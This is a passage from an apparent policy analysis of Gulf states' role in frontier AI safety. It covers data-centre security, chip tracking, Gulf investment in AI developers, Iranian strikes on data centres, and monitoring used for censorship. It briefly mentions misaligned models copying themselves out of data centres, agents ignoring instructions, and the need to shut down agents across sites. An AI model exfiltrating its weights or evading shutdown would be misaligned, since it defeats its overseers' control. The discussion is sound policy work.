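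These measures would also make it harder for a model to copy itself out of a data centre. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against state hackers and against misaligned models overlap substantially, but they leave specific measures against misaligned models to later versions.

Operators cannot simply add this level of security to an Abu Dhabi data centre. The standard is a first draft meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and some of its requirements affect how the facility is built. Current chips also fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300 chips approved for G42 and Humain, relies on a separate processor to keep a model's memory private, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical tampering.

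NIST SP 800-53, the US security catalogue that G42 uses, also has gaps. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that such standards were not designed for training AI. They don't adequately protect checkpoints, which are portable copies of an unfinished model, and their usual monitoring tools may not keep up with the traffic between thousands of chips. The paper covers sites with one owner and one tenant, but G42 rents to many customers, which probably makes its sites harder to secure. The catalogue is still a sensible starting point, since the SL5 draft also builds on it.

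War could also leave model weights unguarded on servers if a strike forces guards and engineers out of a data centre. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again in July 2026.

A cluster that only runs finished models is easier to protect than one that trains them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design with one-way data links. Builders could start on it now with proven technology, but its fixed software and limited connections would suit an emergency service or a defence ministry better than a commercial cloud.

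The Gulf chip conditions probably reduce catastrophic risk by making model weights harder to steal, but nobody outside the deals can say by how much. Even perfect security wouldn't stop an owner from publishing a model's weights, as MBZUAI and TII do.

### Could the chip checks later verify a safety agreement?

Some researchers hope that chip-tracking equipment could eventually be used to enforce safety rules. If governments agreed to require very large models to pass tests for biological weapons risks at set stages of training, inspectors would have to find the large clusters and know what each one was being used for. G42's planned tracking system would help them find the clusters, because it is meant to show where the chips are and who is using them.

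For the second task, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a "workload certificate". When an operator loads a job, it declares whether the chips will train a model or run a finished one, and where in memory the weights and data will be. Secure software then checks the job against the rules, for example by confirming the results of a safety evaluation. Inspectors also look for computing time that no certificate accounts for.

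A determined cheat could still get around this by tampering with a chip so that it sends data without recording it, or by corrupting a processor so that it sends an intact chip instructions that never appear in the log.

A stricter method is to build chips that run each job only after an inspector approves it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as medium and puts it two to five years away. Inspectors might need to see a developer's secret algorithms to judge a job, and the method would be hard to make tamper-proof on existing hardware. A simpler rule in the firmware (the basic software built into a chip) could prevent more than 16 chips from training a model together. Gulf companies are already buying tens of thousands of chips that may never support the strongest checks.

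Privacy also makes it harder to monitor how customers use chips, which Alvarez & Marsal acknowledges can only partly be verified today. If G42 reads what its tenants send to a model, it breaks their confidentiality and may conflict with Gulf data rules. Encrypting a tenant's work protects the model's weights from dishonest data centre employees, but it also stops the data centre from seeing whether the tenant is designing a pathogen. Monitoring only the pattern of computing could be a compromise, but engineers are still developing ways to do this.

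Persuading other governments to trust G42's system may be harder than solving its technical problems. G42 designed the system to satisfy American export officials. Other governments, especially China's, would have little reason to trust records that only G42 and the US government could inspect. An international agreement would need neutral inspectors, or equipment that rival governments could examine together.

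Chip tracking is therefore a useful foundation for safety verification, but neither Washington nor Abu Dhabi appears to be building it for that purpose. G42 has presented its system as a way to comply with American export controls. The company could make its records more useful for safety by noting whether each large job trains a new model and whether the customer has tested that model for dangerous capabilities. Adding this information should cost little once the tracking works, since Alvarez & Marsal puts the whole compliance system for a large AI project at a single-digit percentage of the project's total cost.

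## What do Gulf states stand to gain or lose from frontier safety rules?

The UAE has the most at stake, because it trains its own models, is building data centres for American companies and owns shares in three of the developers that frontier safety rules would bind. Saudi Arabia mainly wants to sell computing power, and Qatar would be affected mostly through its investments. A rule requiring independent tests before a model's release would probably do very little harm to any of the three. Limits on how much computing power developers may use, or inspections by an international body, could do the UAE and Saudi Arabia a great deal of harm. A Gulf government could therefore sincerely support testing and still oppose stronger controls.

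### Gulf stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

MGX, the Abu Dhabi technology investor, has backed all three companies. Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, also chairs MGX, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The sums in the table are for whole funding rounds, except for Humain's, so the other Gulf investors contributed less than the amounts shown.

| Investor | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
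|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (UAE) | Co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026, joined a $65 billion round in May, bought more shares at the November listing | Co-led a $122 billion round in March 2026 | Joined a $20 billion round in January 2026 |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Joined the $65 billion round | None known | Has invested; sum unclear |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | None known | None known | Invested $3 billion, by its own announcement in February 2026 |

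Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) gives the dates of MGX's private rounds, and Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* covers Qatar's part in Anthropic's $65 billion round. xAI has since merged with SpaceX, so xAI's backers presumably now hold SpaceX shares.

MGX has not said how much it paid in each round. *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (Bloomberg, 2026) put its planned contribution in February at hundreds of millions of dollars. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares by the close of trading on 19 November. The share price fell 8.5% the next day, erasing part of that gain.

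MGX may soon own more of OpenAI. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI was seeking $30 billion. A month later, regional funds were still discussing a round of $20–30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). It is unclear whether the round has closed.

MGX owns part of three rival developers, which gives it an unusual reason to want common safety standards. An investor that held only Anthropic might welcome a rule that slowed OpenAI. MGX gains less when customers move from one to the other, but a serious accident at either could bring harsh regulation or a public backlash against both. Requiring every developer to run the same tests would better protect MGX from this risk without putting one of its companies behind another. But a rule that slowed the whole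 industry would reduce the value of all three stakes.

In November, MGX also joined a $5 billion funding round for Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind. Software that designs medicines may also help design toxins. G42's safety framework covers biological models that G42 develops, but not models developed by companies MGX invests in.

### Can Gulf investors influence safety?

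Gulf funds that own Anthropic shares cannot choose its directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, so they can outvote MGX, Qatar's fund and all other ordinary shareholders combined. In practice, the trust elects four directors and the founders' votes decide the other three (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

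Large private investors sometimes negotiate other rights, such as access to confidential information or a non-voting seat at board meetings. EnterpriseAM wrote that it was not yet clear whether MGX's investments came with board seats. It is also unclear whether MGX has any of these rights at OpenAI or xAI.

It is also unclear whether any Gulf investor has asked for safety terms. The closest evidence is a May 2026 social media post in which MGX said it was excited to support Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research", according to The National (2026). Praising a company's safety research is much weaker than making an investment depend on it, and MGX listed computing capacity and products in the same sentence.

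An investor has the most influence while a company is private and raising money. MGX could have made its investment in the new OpenAI round conditional on seeing the results of the company's tests for biological weapons risks. Once OpenAI lists its shares, anyone will be able to buy them, and a single fund's conditions will matter less.

### Dario Amodei's message on Gulf money

Semafor reports that Anthropic at first refused money from the region on national security and moral grounds, then reversed that position. In 2025 WIRED obtained a message in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as accepting that this would "enrich dictators". He called it "a real downside" but thought it was hard to run a business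 on the principle that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success".

Amodei had argued that democracies needed to set the terms on which powerful AI entered the world. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) accuses Anthropic of a double standard. In May 2026 the company published a policy paper saying that democracies, "not authoritarian regimes", must lead in AI, and did not mention that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company. MGX's $20 billion gain shows how large the enrichment Amodei accepted could be.

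The case for taking Gulf money is that frontier development is extremely expensive. Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on computing by June 2026, and had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the year after 30 September. A company that cannot pay for computing will soon stop building frontier models and then have less influence over how others build them. Anthropic's founders and trust also kept control of the board.

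Investors can still influence a company without voting rights, because executives who expect to need more of their money have a reason not to offend them. This should be less of a concern now that Anthropic's listing and a private sale to suppliers have left the company with about $117 billion. None of the seven buyers in the private sale was a Gulf fund.

The episode is also evidence against the idea that Gulf governments sign safety declarations to earn the good safety record they need to invest in frontier developers. Amodei justified the decision by the needs of the business and did not claim that the Gulf governments had become safer partners, so they could probably have bought the same shares without signing anything.

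### Trust, influence and protection from misuse

Washington's trust is clearly valuable to the UAE, but the UAE has earned most of it through means other than safety rules. In exchange for advanced chips, it agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times. Almheiri, the Emirati commercial attaché, wrote in July that trust grows "transaction by transaction". Her examples were chip tracking, investment and trade, and she did not mention testing models for dangerous capabilities. Safety rules might still help the UAE gain the trust of American companies, which have to decide whether to keep their most valuable models in Abu Dhabi or only older ones.

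A country that expects to have to follow international AI rules would benefit from helping to write them. Soliman argued after the Bletchley summit that no AI power outside Europe wanted a repeat of the EU's data-protection law, which became a worldwide standard without their input. An Emirati negotiator might want a test for dangerous models to work in Arabic, or to be affordable for a small developer. These aims are reasonable even for a government that thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

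The Gulf states also have reasons to fear misuse. They are within range of Iran's drones and missiles, and they get much of their drinking water from desalination plants. If a model helped Iranian hackers or an armed group break into the plants' controls, Gulf cities could run short of water within days. Testing models before release would give the plants' operators time to fix the weaknesses a model could exploit, wherever its developer was based.

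The UAE is also unusually exposed to failures of control, because it plans to run half of its federal government operations on AI agents within two years. An agent that ignored its instructions could do more damage in a ministry that depended on it than in one that had kept its old procedures. So the UAE has a practical interest in the testing it endorsed in September, even if no Emirati company ever builds a frontier model.

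### What the attacks on data centres changed

Iran's attacks have made officials pay much more attention to the physical security of data centres. Drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. Reuters dates the first Bahrain strike to March, while CNN dates it to 30 April. Iran also published a list of 29 technology sites it planned to hit, including facilities owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN story in Egypt Independent.

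In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map that purportedly showed the site. Two people told Reuters that the project is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Iran struck the Amazon site in Bahrain again on 21 July, saying that Amazon provided cloud services to American military intelligence.

Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reported that some customers had permanently lost data in both countries. By September Amazon was telling customers to move to other regions. OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its expected 1 GW share of the 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI told Reuters it was making good progress with the UAE on infrastructure, and in November it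 signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services.

Emirati officials were considering interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. They might also store military and other highly sensitive data inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the project's details against the standards expected of critical infrastructure. An insurance executive told CNN that little could be done to harden data centers against bombs, so companies mainly rely on copies elsewhere.

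These plans concern missiles and drones, and no known part of them deals with what a model can do, but they could still affect frontier safety. If copies of a model's weights were kept at several sites, the weights would survive a strike on one site, but each copy would be another target for thieves. Officials would also need a way to stop an AI agent at every site at once if it had to be shut down.

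Opinions differ on whether the war will drive companies away. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) quotes a speaker at a June forum who said that major companies "aren't going to walk away". In August, insurers and brokers told CNN that insurance was becoming much more expensive and that some clients were reconsidering projects. A Gulf government already struggling to reassure tenants may be reluctant to add safety requirements of its own.

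### What safety rules could cost

The effect on demand for computing power depends heavily on the rule. A developer that had to spend two months on outside tests before releasing each model would probably keep its data centre lease, and the tests would need some computing power. But if governments capped the computing power used to train a model, or paused frontier training, developers might cancel their plans. OpenAI's expected share of the Abu Dhabi campus is 1 GW, and Saudi Arabia's Humain wants 3 GW by 2030, so cancellations would leave both states with expensive buildings and too few customers.

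Rules on open-weight models would affect the UAE most. MBZUAI has built its reputation on releasing everything, including training data. A testing requirement would probably not stop it from publishing a model like K2-Horizon, since stronger models are already freely available. But a later model might fail the tests. The university would then have to offer paid or monitored access like any other developer, and its models would lose much of what makes them distinctive.

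Inspection is the hardest problem. The UAE already accepts some foreign oversight by letting American officials check its regulated chips, but an international inspectorate would answer to many governments, possibly including Iran's. A register of large AI clusters would help inspectors find them, but it would also help anyone planning to attack them. The UAE could ask that only a small, trusted team know the exact locations, but rival governments would then have to rely on that team's word.

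Admitting inspectors might benefit Gulf states by giving Iran a weaker excuse to attack their data centres. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that a data centre can hold military and commercial data at the same time and has no label showing which it holds. Inspectors might help if they could confirm that a cluster did only civilian work. However, Tehran might not believe them, and some Gulf clusters may well do military work.

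### When "safety" means control

Human rights critics object that an authoritarian government can use the language of safety to justify watching its people and controlling what they read. Biddle calls Abu Dhabi a repressive and authoritarian monarchy. He quotes Anthropic's policy paper on China's use of AI to censor speech and repress dissidents, but notes that the paper does not condemn such uses in themselves.

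The objection matters in practice because some safeguards against catastrophe could also be used for censorship. In its framework, G42 promises real-time monitoring and filters on users' prompts for any model that crosses a threshold. A filter that catches questions about growing a pathogen could also catch questions about a jailed dissident if its list of topics were changed, and logs that identify a would-be attacker could also identify the dissident's supporters.

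MBZUAI's tests of K2-Horizon are a small example of how safety testing and censorship can mix. One test checks whether the model refuses "hostile" requests about the royal family and government bodies. This is ordinary good practice if those requests are threats and fraud, but it rewards censorship if they include political criticism. Another test checks whether the model gives balanced answers to leading questions about the UAE, which should discourage censorship.

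Gulf officials and media present the relationship between AI and the state more favourably. Qatar's communications minister told the UN that human rights should remain central to public trust in AI. *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026), an editorial in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, argues that advanced technology and "reliable government" can strengthen each other. This may be true of public services, but the worry about surveillance remains, since a government that runs those services efficiently can also read its citizens' messages.

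The objection applies much more to monitoring than to testing. Evaluators don't need any information about a model's users to test whether it would help a novice make a weapon. Monitoring requires that information, so it matters who can read the logs, how long the company keeps them and whether a court can stop the police from searching them. A foreign government that wanted Gulf cooperation on frontier safety could avoid much of the danger by starting with tests before release.

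### How analysts explain Gulf motives

Soliman comes closest to describing sincere middle-power diplomacy, in which states too small to set the rules alone try to shape them with others. He wrote in 2023 that Saudi Arabia had supported the G20's work on AI and presented the views of the group's non-Western members, while the UAE had championed the technology industry and welcomed different views on governance. He relied on the two states' actions in international forums, which are fair evidence that they wanted influence but little evidence of whether they feared a catastrophe. He was also writing before most of the agreements that now make up their record.

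Albous and colleagues give the best support for the view that Gulf states are building a reputation. They warned of "ethicswashing" because the national strategies contained few binding rules. Reputation is worth money to these governments. Daniel Benaim, a former American official, told Reuters that the war had been an "economic earthquake" for states that had long marketed themselves as safe havens. But weak rules can also result from a shortage of specialists or a general dislike of regulation, so they do not prove that the principles were for show.

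Other analysts focus more on business and American pressure. EnterpriseAM sees MGX's investments in competing developers as copying the UAE's foreign policy of being "a neutral, agnostic investor and partner to all". That describes MGX's choice among American companies well, but is less accurate about the United States and China, because the UAE had to cut AI ties with China to get American chips. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington turned investment in data centres into a "loyalty test" and then also used the buildings for military purposes.

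American pressure explains the chip tracking and the break with Chinese suppliers better than it explains the UAE's support for the September Call, which Washington did not join. The UAE may have signed because it wanted influence or a good reputation, or because it was really concerned about AI safety.
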